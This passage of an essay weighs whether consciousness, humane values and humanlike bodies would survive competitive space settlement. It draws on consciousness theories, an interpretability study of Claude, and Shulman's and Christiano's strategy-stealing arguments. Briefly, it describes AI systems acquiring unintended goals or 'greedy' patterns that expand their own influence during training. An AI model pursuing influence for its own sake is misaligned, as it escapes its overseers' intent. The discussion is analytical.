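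### Whether sentience is an expense

Bostrom's first scenario becomes much more likely if a mind can save resources by doing without experience. In the same 2004 discussion, Jeff Medina denied that this would save anything, arguing that blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. But blind people lack the information that eyes provide as well as the experience of seeing, while the worrying competitor would have all the information and none of the experience. Medina also wondered whether anyone could remove consciousness, even in theory, from a sufficiently intelligent mind that thinks about its own thinking, and that doubt is harder to answer.

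Wilson replied that a mind without subjective experience was possible and would be substantially more efficient, perhaps massively so. He regarded subjective experience as a by-product of inconsistent reasoning and of humans' poor view of their own minds. He thought a perfect reasoner would see more of its inner workings than we do and would not need the patchwork that gives us the sense of being a unified self. He did not measure the gain in efficiency. He also conceded that engineers could keep improving a mind enormously, perhaps indefinitely, without removing its subjectivity, although he thought it would always lag behind the perfect reasoner.

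Sentience may come with any mind capable enough to model itself and its surroundings. It may instead be a feature of some designs but not of others that work equally well. Or it may use resources and be removable, as Wilson thought.

If sentience comes with capability, the uninhabited economy cannot arise as long as competition favours capable minds, but the drudgery of the second scenario still could. If conscious and unconscious designs perform equally well, selection favours neither, and the outcome depends on chance and on what the founders chose. Founders could then insist on conscious designs without a competitive disadvantage, but they would find it hard to check that later generations obeyed, because performance would not show which minds were conscious. Competition works directly against sentience only if sentience makes a mind less efficient, and then even a difference of a tenth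 of a per cent matters in the long run.

Consciousness researchers have no agreed theory that would settle whether a mind without experience could do everything that a conscious one does. The field had become so fragmented that in 2022 the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held a debate between supporters of rival theories, including global workspace, higher-order and integrated information theories (Mudrik, 2025). These theories conflict on this question.

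### Theories that tie consciousness to useful work

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness. At any moment, a little information enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read, and a person can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that being conscious of something means that it has entered this workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". If they are right, a mind as flexible as ours must have something that does the same job, and would therefore be conscious. This is the first possibility, that sentience comes with capability.

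The theory also makes Bostrom's outsourcing look less bleak. A brain is already a collection of modules, so dividing the labour does not rule out experience. On this theory, experience depends on whether the modules share a workspace. A market in which each module trades separately with a few others would not have one, but a bundle of modules whose executive broadcasts the same information to all of them might.

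Some evidence now suggests that a workspace can arise simply because it is useful. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a program trained to predict and produce text (results also presented in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, July 2026). For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand sample texts to separate what the model is generally ready to put into words from what it happens to be writing. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any stage of processing.

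These patterns were involved in silent reasoning as well as speech. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared inside the model. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave the franc as the country's old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the patterns altogether, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

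Nobody designed this division of labour. It emerged while the model was being trained to predict text, before Anthropic trained it further to act as an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible thought, one that brains and machines both arrive at. If their theory is right, that would be good news for sentience under competition. But the model learned from human writing, so it may have picked up a human way of organising thought that a machine bred to mine asteroids would not. The experiments also show how much a system can do without the workspace. Competition might preserve the workspace in probes that face unfamiliar star systems and remove it from workers whose tasks never change.

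Higher-order theories add that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Supporters often cite blindsight, in which people with damage to part of their visual system can guess where an object is better than chance, while reporting that they see nothing. The visual information guides their behaviour, but they don't represent themselves as seeing.

Keeping track of one's own mental states helps catch mistakes, which again suggests that capable minds will tend to be conscious. Wilson meant his perfect reasoner as an example of a mind without subjectivity, but on this account its superior view of its own workings might make it more conscious than a human. However, a competitor would need only as much self-monitoring as was worth the resources it used. Gurnee and colleagues mention newer versions of the theory in which the higher-order state can be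 as simple as a tag marking how reliable another state is. Bostrom's uploads might also outsource the monitoring to a firm that inspects their goals. It is unclear whether an upload and its inspector would then count as a single system that represents itself, so competition could more easily remove consciousness under higher-order theories than under workspace theory.

### Theories that allow an unconscious rival

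Finding a workspace in a machine would show that it feels something only if access to information is enough for experience. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be in a given state. Bostrom fears the loss of phenomenal consciousness, but the experiments on Claude concern access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how the two are related.

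In another of the invited commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long explain why it is risky to apply workspace theory to machines. Scientists developed the theory mainly to explain why some states in a human brain are conscious and others aren't. Comparing those states can't show whether experience also depends on something they all share, such as a living body or a particular kind of nervous system. If it does, the theory could be correct for humans and still give the wrong answer for machines.

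They also doubt that the findings establish a full workspace. The model clearly has some representations that it can report and reason with, but these may have little to do with one another and may not form a single stream. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* makes this criticism more harshly, on the grounds that language models lack the separate modules and feedback that older accounts of the workspace relied on. Dehaene and Naccache list similar differences, but regard the supposed gap between access and experience as an illusion that will fade as the science improves. Butlin and his co-authors call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found by examining the inner workings of language models, but conclude that they should make people only modestly more inclined to think such models have experiences.

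None of this evidence bears on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure (roughly, how far its parts influence one another as a unified whole) rather than to what the system computes. On this theory, a network in which signals flow only forwards has no consciousness, while one with feedback loops may have some. But a network without loops can reproduce what a looped network does for as many steps as the loopless network has layers, as Gurnee and colleagues note in a different context. An equally capable unconscious design is therefore possible for any fixed number of steps.

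In this second possibility, conscious and unconscious designs both work, and engineering costs would decide which spread. Looped networks could have the advantage because they reuse the same hardware at each step, while a forward-only copy needs a new layer for each one. But an ordinary computer can imitate a looped network in software without having the same physical structure. If such computers were the cheapest option, competition would remove consciousness as a side effect, and no change in behaviour would reveal it.

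Biological views most directly support Bostrom's fear. Some hold that experience depends on fine details of how living nervous systems work that present computers cannot reproduce. Others hold that living cells matter for a reason beyond the functions they perform. If cells are necessary for such a reason, a machine could match every human ability and feel nothing. A sentient probe would then have to carry living tissue, which is as poor a cargo as a human crew, so almost all probes would be built without sentience.

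The outlook is less clear if the fine details are useful, because engineers would then have a reason to imitate them. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological views into two kinds and finds neither entirely compelling. He observes that their supporters often don't make clear which property of animals computers supposedly lack, or why it should matter. Until they name that property, nobody can work out how much keeping it would disadvantage a competitor.

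### What a fully competitive world might contain

Carlsmith compares the standard nightmare to a very demanding employer who gives staff no holidays, or just enough to keep them working. Intense competition might eliminate consciousness in the same way. This fear rests on a general rule about optimisation. If two things merely tend to go together, and a strong enough process selects for one, the other will eventually disappear.

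He tests the fear by imagining the most competitive world he can, where selection constantly favours agents that want power, growth and resources for their own sake. He calls these agents locusts, a word he came to regret because it makes them sound like pests. They would need capable minds to build spaceships and outwit rivals who were trying to do the same. If consciousness comes with such minds, which he leaves open, a locust world would contain a great deal of it.

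A member of Carlsmith's audience doubted that locusts needed to be clever. A superintelligent ancestor might find it most efficient to release a simple, fast-growing blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that this could happen, but expected a blight to struggle once it met intelligent opponents or unfamiliar problems. Sentience might therefore depend on continued rivalry, because a lineage could safely lose its intelligence only after it had beaten all its rivals.

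Carlsmith is less hopeful about the other goods on his list. Pleasure might survive if it amounts to agents getting what they want, but he finds this harder to believe than the case for consciousness. Cooperation could be an advantage, and something like friendship might come with it, though that would do little for anyone too weak to be a useful partner. Some people hope beauty will follow from good engineering, but he remarks that missiles and factories are not very beautiful. Variety may be safer, because competitors have no single ranking from best to worst. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses on land, so a competitive world might keep changing and support many ways of life.

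Trade would not protect these values. When another listener suggested that markets reward whatever people want, Carlsmith answered that they respond to whoever can pay. Unconscious agents that wanted only staples and paper clips could trade happily with each other, and new factories would open to meet their demand. This economy would be thriving by market standards, much like the one Bostrom describes in which nobody is conscious.

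Competition could also keep sentience but make it miserable. The most successful strategy might involve great suffering or exploitation, and Carlsmith worries that agents who never think about this would have an advantage over those who do. Some might change their minds if they reflected, but reflecting could use up the time they had gained by not doing so earlier. Wilson wrote in 2004 that a human stripped of subjective experience would lose ordinary empathy and could only work out that somebody else was in pain by abstract calculation. If conscious and unconscious agents shared an economy, the unconscious ones might have little reason to treat the conscious ones gently.

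Whether machines could suffer is even less certain than whether they could be conscious. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that thinking something is bad does not itself feel bad, and that pain and emotion may depend on a body or on nonverbal ways of representing value. In the experiments on Claude, when researchers supplied the start of an answer that went against the model's preferences, the word "but" sometimes appeared among its internal patterns, although its reply raised no objection. This is a sign of conflict, but it could occur without distress. Competition might therefore produce minds that are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain.

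If machines can feel, selection will favour whichever feelings keep them working, pleasant or not. Carlsmith compares a locust world to wild nature, which thoughtful people already disagree about. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, so nobody should simply let it happen. If pain were the most efficient way to keep a worker at its task, a world that kept sentience could be worse than one that lost it.

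## The case that humane settlers can copy the fastest strategy

In the models described so far, settlers who want good lives mostly spend resources on them during the race, which leaves less for building probes. Shulman replied in 2012 that they can wait. Humane settlers, whom he calls Eudaimonians, should spread at close to the highest possible speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then spend their resources on living well. Until then, they would behave in almost the same way as rivals who care only about spreading.

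### What it costs to carry a purpose

Shulman guesses that a probe's program, star charts and engineering library could fill many exabytes. Instructions to create good lives at the end of the journey would add perhaps a billionth to that. A billionth of one exabyte is a gigabyte, which can hold the text of about a thousand long novels.

The loss of speed would be smaller still, because memory is only a small part of a probe. Engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment could weigh orders of magnitude more. If they weigh a thousand times as much as the memory, the order adds about a trillionth to the probe's mass, which is also Shulman's figure for the loss of speed. Over 10 billion light years, the humane settlers would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the all-out ones, a distance light crosses in less than four days. Uneven gaps between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from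 supernovae would all make a bigger difference.

In Hanson's model, being outnumbered hurts a lineage more than arriving late, but so small a handicap still hardly matters. Suppose humane colonies found a trillionth fewer daughter colonies in each generation. At 300 light years a hop, a journey of 3 billion light years takes 10 million generations, by the end of which the humane settlers have lost a thousandth of one per cent relative to their rivals. If Shulman's guess is a thousand times too low, they lose about 1%. If it is a million times too low, the all-out settlers end up outnumbering them by 22,000 to one, at least while empty systems remain plentiful.

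The argument also depends on the race ending, which it does because the reachable universe is limited in size. In a race of a trillion trillion light years, the same tiny penalty would leave the humane settlers a trillion light years behind, and faster rivals would have surrounded them long before then.

Error correction would keep a probe's orders intact in flight. If radiation flipped one bit in a million on each flight, a probe that carried three copies of its gigabyte of orders and took the majority reading of each bit would end about one flight in 40 with at least one error. With seven copies, fewer than one flight in three trillion would end with an error, and no lineage will make nearly that many flights. Error correction of the orders would not protect the minds that interpret them.

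### When haste stops paying

Shulman expects the settlers who fall behind the frontier to find very wasteful ways of helping those ahead. They might take apart solar systems to build multistage rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up, or turn galaxy clusters into telescopes and send the leaders advice that raises their speed by a trillionth. Humane settlers would do some of this too, wherever it gained more territory for good lives than it used up.

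Burning galaxies for speed gains settlers less as space fills up. Settlers may spread from an early galaxy to thousands of others, so a little extra speed there matters a great deal. They have nowhere further to go from the last galaxy within reach, so humane settlers have no reason to burn it, and they would cut back well before then. In a sphere of settled space, the outermost tenth of the radius holds 27% of the volume, so even settlers who burned everything until they were nine-tenths of the way out would keep more than a quarter of their territory intact.

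Distance also limits how long a colony can be useful to the frontier. A ship that leaves late and flies no faster than the leaders never catches them, so eventually a colony can help only by sending signals. If the frontier moves at 0.832c, as in the worked example, a message from 1,000 light years behind takes about 6,000 years to arrive. If the frontier moves at 0.99c, the message takes 100,000 years. Many colonies might therefore have little left to contribute, so they could begin to live well long before anyone reached the last galaxy.

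### Humanness arrives later

Shulman's figures apply to values carried as instructions, not to people. Human crews are too heavy to compete, and even an upload needs power and computing hardware to stay awake for the 333-year flight in the worked example. Shulman notes that probes must devote much of their mass to engines, fuel and shielding, which leaves less room for computation. A lineage that kept humanlike minds awake aboard every probe would incur a speed penalty many orders of magnitude above a trillionth.

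Under this plan, human life and culture can survive by staying behind the frontier and spreading later. The order can specify what the probes should build, or it can tell them to obey messages that arrive after the frontier has passed. A human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, although a child also needs parents, a language and a culture. An upload would need much more memory, but it could be sent later as a signal. The founders' way of life would be absent from the frontier for as long as the race lasted, without being abandoned.

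Sentience could be absent from the frontier in the same way, which would matter less than Bostrom's argument suggests as long as the order survives. But some of the probes' control systems might be sentient anyway. In the comments on Shulman's post, one reader worried that a probe running out of energy might feel something like starvation. Shulman accepted that this was possible, and that such minds might fare about as badly as they could, but thought it would hardly change the total because so many more resources would go to the good lives created in settled systems. His answer holds only if those lives are eventually created.

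### Patience

In the same discussion, Hanson agreed that anyone who controlled a large part of the frontier at the start could control a large part of the unburned space at the end. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and leave each system's resources alone until it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He wrote that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

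This is a fair answer to the problem of temptation. People break long-term plans because they get bored, grow old or want something now, and engineers need not build those traits into a machine. But the engineers must then know how to keep a machine's goals fixed for millions of years while it goes on solving new problems. If they can't, a machine designed to be patient offers no more security than a patient founder.

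Another reader asked why anybody would pay for happiness so far away when plain replicators would be easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would take huge resources, and that a fleet of mere replicators is not an exciting cause. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defence against other settlers, scientific information and perhaps some material from nearby stars. He might be right about the first expedition, which would need many supporters, but public enthusiasm no longer matters once a single eccentric can afford a launch.

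### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied similar reasoning to any long competition. Suppose you want to fill the universe with happy people, while a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If you spent everything on happiness today, he would take the rest of space, so you would instead gather resources as he does, or join with others to stop him, and shape the world to your liking later.

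Christiano named the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers a rival AI with goals its makers did not intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes "steal" an opponent's winning strategy by making a harmless first move and then playing as the opponent would have.

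Christiano took this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what others lose. Suppose 100 equal players compete for the galaxies and 99 of them want good lives. If those 99 all copy whatever the last one does, all 100 are in the same position, so the 99 can together expect 99% of the total.

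Taylor also showed that minorities have no such guarantee. In her example, each player chooses one of many actions, and only those who choose the most popular one share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a randomly chosen action. With 100 actions to choose from, everyone outside the majority can together expect no more than 1% of the prize, however cleverly they play, because they can't see what to copy in time. The race for empty stars is much less lopsided, since a small group can still land first somewhere. But the symmetry alone won't protect humane settlers who begin as a minority, so the case for them needs an argument about how space settlement works.

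Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has criticised it for years, added in the comments that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano said he was particularly worried about people who hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. These failures would happen before the race to settle space begins, and they would determine how many humane settlers take part.

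### Rivals who have no reason to agree

Carlsmith thinks critics of competition often conflate two problems. In the first, everyone ends up worse off than they needed to be. The burning of the cosmic commons that Hanson describes can work like this, and so can an arms race in which two countries build arsenals that neither wants. All the parties would prefer to go slower, so they all have a reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier to trust. Even a machine that wanted only to make paper clips would sign, because it couldn't make them from resources that had already been burned.

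The second problem is the locust, which wants growth for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines settlers who reach a new galaxy and could burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Humane settlers and the paper clip machine would refuse, but the locust would go ahead. It wouldn't sign an agreement to stop, because burning the galaxy doesn't require it to give up anything it wants. It also wouldn't agree to stop building weapons, because it likes building them.

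A small model of Wei Dai's illustrates Carlsmith's first problem and helps show how much it matters. Two rivals each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy. Each burns some of what it has, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If both want to finish with as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and finishes with three-quarters. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, each would have finished with almost a whole galaxy.

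If one rival is instead a locust that burns its entire half galaxy whatever happens, the humane side's best response depends on how much new territory is at stake.

| New territory at stake | Humane side burns | Humane share of the new territory | Humane side's final holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 galaxies | 0.5 (everything) | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 galaxy | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Half a galaxy | Nothing | 0% | 0.5 |

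When there is a lot of new territory to win, humane settlers copy the locusts completely and split it evenly with them. When there is little, they could still copy the locusts, but they would rather keep what they have. So Shulman is right about the early race, when each galaxy burned may win many others. Near the end, if humane settlers are as patient as he recommends, they lose the last contested regions to the locusts but keep the resources they would have spent fighting for them.

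The model assumes that burning twice as much always helps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, doubts this. He hadn't looked into it closely, but he thought a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the highest speed, and that burning more would add almost nothing. If he is right, the locust would gain very little at any stage by burning more. Wei Dai replied that settlers can always use more resources to send additional ships and escorts, even when the ships can't go any faster.

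### What settlers cannot put off

Shulman's plan works for anything that humane settlers can postpone, and building a good society is the clearest case. Most of Carlsmith's other examples are things the settlers would have to do, or avoid doing, during the race.

Humane settlers cannot postpone their moral constraints until the last galaxy is settled. A rival may lie, steal and break truces whenever that helps it, while a lineage that thinks such conduct wrong has to refrain from the start. The same applies to tyranny and exploitation, if those turn out to win. Carlsmith points out that the evidence that free societies do better than dictatorships covers only about a century and very few of the possible political systems. Humane settlers also cannot postpone protecting frail biological people, if any are still alive, and an enemy could threaten those people to extract concessions. Some values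 may also be easier to persuade people of than others, which would keep winning their holders converts.

Caution and reflection are harder to judge. Suppose two groups share a home star, and one spends a thousand years deciding what it wants before it launches anything. If its probes are no faster than its rival's, the rival will reach every system in every direction first, leaving it almost nothing. If it had started from its own star some distance away, it would have lost only the territory that its rival reached during the delay. But most of this reflection can happen after launch if the probes carry an order to wait for instructions, since a message travels faster than a probe. The founders would still need to decide beforehand whether to expand at all, and how to stop a rival from forging the messages.

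Preventing value drift may take far more resources than carrying the values does, and a rival that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip the precautions. Suppose humane colonies in the worked example use 1% of their resources to inspect their own minds and those of their daughter colonies. Each must then stay about a month longer before it launches, which slows the lineage by roughly one part in 4,000, or 250 million times Shulman's figure. All-out colonies that stay as long can launch 1% more probes. Over the roughly 330 hops it takes to cross the Milky Way, they would outnumber the careful ones by about 28 to one if empty systems stayed plentiful. If inspection takes only a millionth of a colony's resources, the effect over the same distance is negligible. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, because nobody has built a mind whose values need to last that long.

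### Settlers who are afraid of causing suffering

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalises these worries. It holds that some values encourage expansion more than others, so, all else equal, we should expect the civilisations with the most resources to have the more expansionist values. Buhler considers this trivially true but is unsure how large the effect is. He expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more than selection between civilisations, unless somebody permanently fixes the civilisation's values early on. He gives two reasons the effect might be weak and thinks Shulman's reply is the better one, though still quite open to challenge.

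In a follow-up essay, Buhler looked for a value that settlers can't put aside until later, and chose the wish to avoid suffering. He imagines two groups who both want to fill the stars with happy lives, but only the first counts suffering as bad. That group must consider how much suffering its expansion will cause per unit of happiness, and it has a reason to slow down and reduce that ratio, while the second group launches at once.

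The first group has to do some of its work early. Minds that suffer might be useful for settling a system, so the group must decide before it begins whether to use them. It must also prepare for conflict with strangers before it meets any. It has more to lose from corrupted values, because a machine that can create joy may be only a small error away from creating agony. Buhler also observes that the people who worry most about suffering today are often doubtful about settling space. If that link persists, many of them will never compete. Those who join the faster group to make it more careful will tend to lose influence, because they slow it down.

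Settlers who weigh suffering against happiness would still give up only a limited amount of territory to reduce suffering. Suppose full-speed expansion would produce ten units of happiness and two of suffering, and a safeguard could halve the suffering. Settlers who weigh the two equally would accept the safeguard if it reduced their territory by up to 11% over the whole race. Above that, they would do more good without it. Far-sighted settlers of this kind would therefore not let caution ruin them, although they would still cause some of the suffering they hoped to avoid. Settlers who hold that they must never cause suffering, whatever the benefits, have no such limit and could lose almost everything.

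Readers of Buhler's thesis disagreed about its strength. One suggested there may be only a few routes to the most advanced technology, and that if every route requires using suffering minds, civilisations that refuse will remain weak and be overrun by others. Another thought selection within our own civilisation was fairly weak, since the people competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average. This reader added that strong selection needs many different agents competing over a long time. Buhler replied that the race that would select most strongly for expansion has not started.

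### A contest that can destroy the prize

Wei Dai's main objection to strategy-stealing would apply even if everyone cared only about outcomes and had no moral constraints. The symmetry argument requires a unit-sum game, so it doesn't apply to a contest in which everyone can lose.

He illustrates this with a game between two players, one more generous than the other. The generous player values her own victory at 3 and her rival's at 2, perhaps because she thinks his world would be tolerable. The other player values his own victory at 3 and hers at 0. If both lose, both get nothing. She moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If she passes, he gets the same choice, and if he passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

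We can solve the game by starting with his turn. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to him (60% of 3), passing is worth 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so he will press. She can predict this, so she knows that passing is worth 1.2 to her (60% of 2). Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8, and surrendering gives her 2 for certain. She therefore surrenders, and the less generous player wins without taking any risk.

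She had the same button and the same odds, so she could have copied his strategy, but she chose not to because a ruined world would be worse for her than a defeat. Negotiation doesn't remove the problem either, because the result is already efficient, meaning neither can do better without making the other worse off. He has the advantage because he can credibly threaten to risk everything.

The game is less troubling when the rival is a locust. The generous player surrenders only because she values his victory at more than 1.8. If she thought a locust world was worthless, she would press the button, and they would each face a 40% chance of ruin. So Wei Dai's argument mainly concerns decent settlers who yield to tolerable but more reckless rivals, while Carlsmith's concerns rivals so bad that nobody would willingly yield to them. Refusing to yield helps in the first case but makes catastrophe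 more likely in the second.

Greenblatt replies that the long-run contest is still close to unit-sum for people who care mostly about resources in the distant future, provided AI reliably does what its owners want. One exception he allows is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Anyone able to trigger it could hold all of settled space to ransom. Wei Dai thinks large wars are another exception, because the mere possibility of war makes threats worthwhile. He also mentions uses of black holes whose value rises faster than the mass put into them, so dividing the mass in half would reduce its total value.

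How serious this is depends on how easily settlers could destroy what they are fighting over. One star system among billions is a small loss, so a threat to burn it would not make anyone surrender a galaxy. The generous player is in trouble if a rival can threaten to destroy everything by making space itself decay, but physicists do not know whether that is possible.

### Where locust values would come from

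A critic of strategy-stealing can choose the most dangerous opponent imaginable. When an audience member pressed Carlsmith on this, he admitted that it was "a little cheat-sy". He said it would be astonishing if no possible set of values had any advantage over humane ones. He also said that locusts are an odd case, which he constructed by taking something people hope to agree not to do and supposing that somebody wants it for its own sake. Real competition might never produce locusts, which leaves open what process would.

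The best-documented cases of selection involve creatures that can't plan. *Why might the future be good?* uses this inability to explain why living things are selfish. An animal doesn't work out what to do today from a distant goal, so evolution could make it multiply only by giving it drives that lead directly to reproduction. Organisations behave a little like this too. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while others struggle to grow as a means to something else without compromising their aims. Values are also passed on unreliably. Children don't inherit their parents' values intact, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of the people it hires.

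If future minds can plan ahead and copy their values exactly, Christiano expects selection to stop favouring selfishness and start favouring patience. Just as patient investors accumulate more wealth than impatient ones, the people who care most today about what happens in a thousand years would have the most influence then. On this account, a patient humane settler and a patient locust would look equally fit, except that only the locust is willing to burn resources wastefully.

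Commenters objected that this assumes people would build such stable, far-sighted minds before much more evolution took place, and that those minds could compete with messier designs that might be more efficient. Christiano put the chance that people would manage the transition at between 50% and 90%. He added that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak to him in the long run. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes his optimism on different grounds, arguing that people with our values could have disproportionate influence and still fail to make the future go well.

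Locust values might also develop gradually in settlers who started with better ones. If valuing power for its own sake brings even a slight advantage, as Carlsmith suspects, a settler who partly values it that way could do better than a humane one, and a full locust could do better than either. Something similar might happen during AI training. Buhler cites an earlier scenario of Christiano's in which training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Exact copying would not prevent this in a probe that has to learn, because the probe may slowly come to want whatever helped it succeed before.

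Finally, somebody could build locusts on purpose. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely among those who will negotiate over space, and Shulman's point about public enthusiasm suggests that few people would pay for locusts. Neither argument rules out a lone enthusiast or a careless engineer. If launches are cheap and a single small probe can start a lineage, one such probe is enough, provided it launches early enough to reach systems that are still empty.

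## The case that humanlike settlements last in three-dimensional space

Slower settlers might last without winning the race to new stars, because a rival that reaches the next star first does not drive them from the ones they already occupy. Two things might protect humanlike settlers. First, bodies that move, see and handle objects may suit any physical world, in which case something like them would stay useful or keep reappearing. Second, most of the volume of an expanding region lies behind its frontier, where the race has already passed. The first applies only to humanlike settlers, while the second would protect any slow lineage, whatever its values or form.

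### Whether physical space favours humanlike bodies

Evolution often produces the same design from different starting points, which biologists call convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar outlines because they all had to swim fast. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has argued from cases like these that evolution has a limited number of workable solutions, and that something like a human was likely to be one of them.

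The same reasoning might apply to space. Settlers must find ore, pick it up, carry it and build with it, so they need senses, a way to move and some equivalent of hands. Every world has three dimensions and the same physics, so bodies with these parts should remain useful however far settlement spreads.

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum extends part of this argument to designed life in *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, a Nautilus extract from his 2021 book. He imagines a probe clever enough to plan its offspring instead of leaving them to random mutation. It would still need to vary them, so one daughter might swim and another fly. The swimmer might then build one kind of offspring for deep water and another for shallow. Every design would involve trade-offs, and each machine would compete with others just as clever. Kershenbaum concludes that many principles behind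 life on Earth would still apply and doubts that such beings would design themselves to live for ever.

This is a good reason to think that designed life cannot escape every constraint, but it doesn't favour the human shape. A crab, an elephant and a crane with a camera can all see and lift things. Convergence also depends on surroundings. Legs are useful on firm ground under gravity, and lungs need air. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, published in Nautilus, the astrophysicist Martin Rees expects the most ambitious construction to happen in open space, where robots could assemble huge, very thin mirrors in zero gravity. Any shape that machines living there converge on will be one that suits a vacuum.

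Convergence also happens when separate lineages face the same problem. Settlers from one home star inherit their designs and can change them on purpose, so they don't have to rediscover the human body. It might evolve again if life began on a planet they left alone, but on Earth that took about four billion years.

Rees thinks people may give up the human form before they reach another star. Nautilus' *Humans Living on Mars May Not Be Human for Long* (2023) reports his forecast that a small colony of adventurers will live on Mars by 2100, out of reach of regulators on Earth. He expects them to use genetic engineering and implants to cope with harsh conditions, and to become a different species within a few hundred years. Some may then replace flesh with electronics, which would make them nearly immortal, and set off into the galaxy. In this forecast, they change because the human body is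 badly suited to Mars, not because rivals force them to.

On the SETI League's website, Rees argues that Darwinian selection favoured aggression in our ancestors, but that successors who design themselves need not be aggressive or expansionist. On his forecast, humanness could disappear from space even without the competition that worries Hanson.

### Whether a viable body can compete

Humanlike settlers could stay viable, in the sense that they could feed and repair themselves, and still be displaced by rivals that made better use of the same resources. Horses can pull carts as well as they ever did, but lorries took over most of the haulage, and many of the horses that remain in rich countries are kept because people enjoy riding them.

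In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) argues that as settlement spreads, the frontier makes up a shrinking share of all territory, so success depends increasingly on making better use of matter already claimed. Moravec thinks the best use is computation. He expects settled space to gradually become a vast computer network, where programs trade their work for memory and processing time, and those that can't earn enough of these shrink and disappear.

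An uploaded human would be at a disadvantage there. Moravec notes that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so an upload would need at least a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. He estimates that a human mind fits in less than 10¹⁵ bits, but that the body and surroundings would take a thousand times as much. If space were rented by the bit, one embodied human would pay as much as roughly a thousand bodiless minds. The upload would also have to translate every transaction into something it could picture, such as coins or books, and then back into an idea. A few humans might make a living from art with a human flavour. Moravec expects most to drop the simulated body and then, like Bostrom's uploads, to replace their own mental processes with purchased ones until nothing human remained.

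Moravec credits even a chess program with a kind of consciousness, so he is describing a loss of humanness, not of sentience. He also expects human lives to return as simulations, because the great minds of the network would sometimes think about the past in such detail that the people they remembered would live again. A tiny fraction of those minds' effort would be enough for all of human history to happen many times over. But these people would exist only as long as someone else found them interesting.

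In *The Senses Have No Future* (1997), Moravec predicts that physical bodies will last longer at the frontier, where robots race to claim territory. Behind it, established neighbours leave one another little room to expand, so they compete through pressure, infiltration and persuasion. To keep up, robots convert their own limbs and sense organs into computing elements. Eventually, a faster wave of computing matter overtakes the robots still doing physical work at the frontier.

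The argument that competition would select against humanlike bodies depends on everyone having to compete in the same market. A settlement that owned its star system and made everything it needed could keep whatever bodies it liked, however inefficient, provided nobody could take the system away. Humanlike bodies would then last because their owners held territory. How much territory slower settlers could hold depends on geometry.

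### Frontier and interior

When the radius of a settled region doubles, the area of its frontier grows fourfold and its volume grows eightfold. Suppose the frontier includes everywhere within 300 light years of the edge, the length of one hop in the earlier worked example. In a region 1,000 light years in radius, two-thirds of the volume is frontier. At 10,000 light years the figure is 9%, and at a million it is less than a tenth of a per cent.

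Those figures are for a sphere of evenly filled space. The disc of the Milky Way is only about 1,000 light years thick, so a wave of settlement wider than that spreads mostly in two dimensions until it reaches other galaxies. In the disc, the frontier makes up about 6% of a region 10,000 light years in radius.

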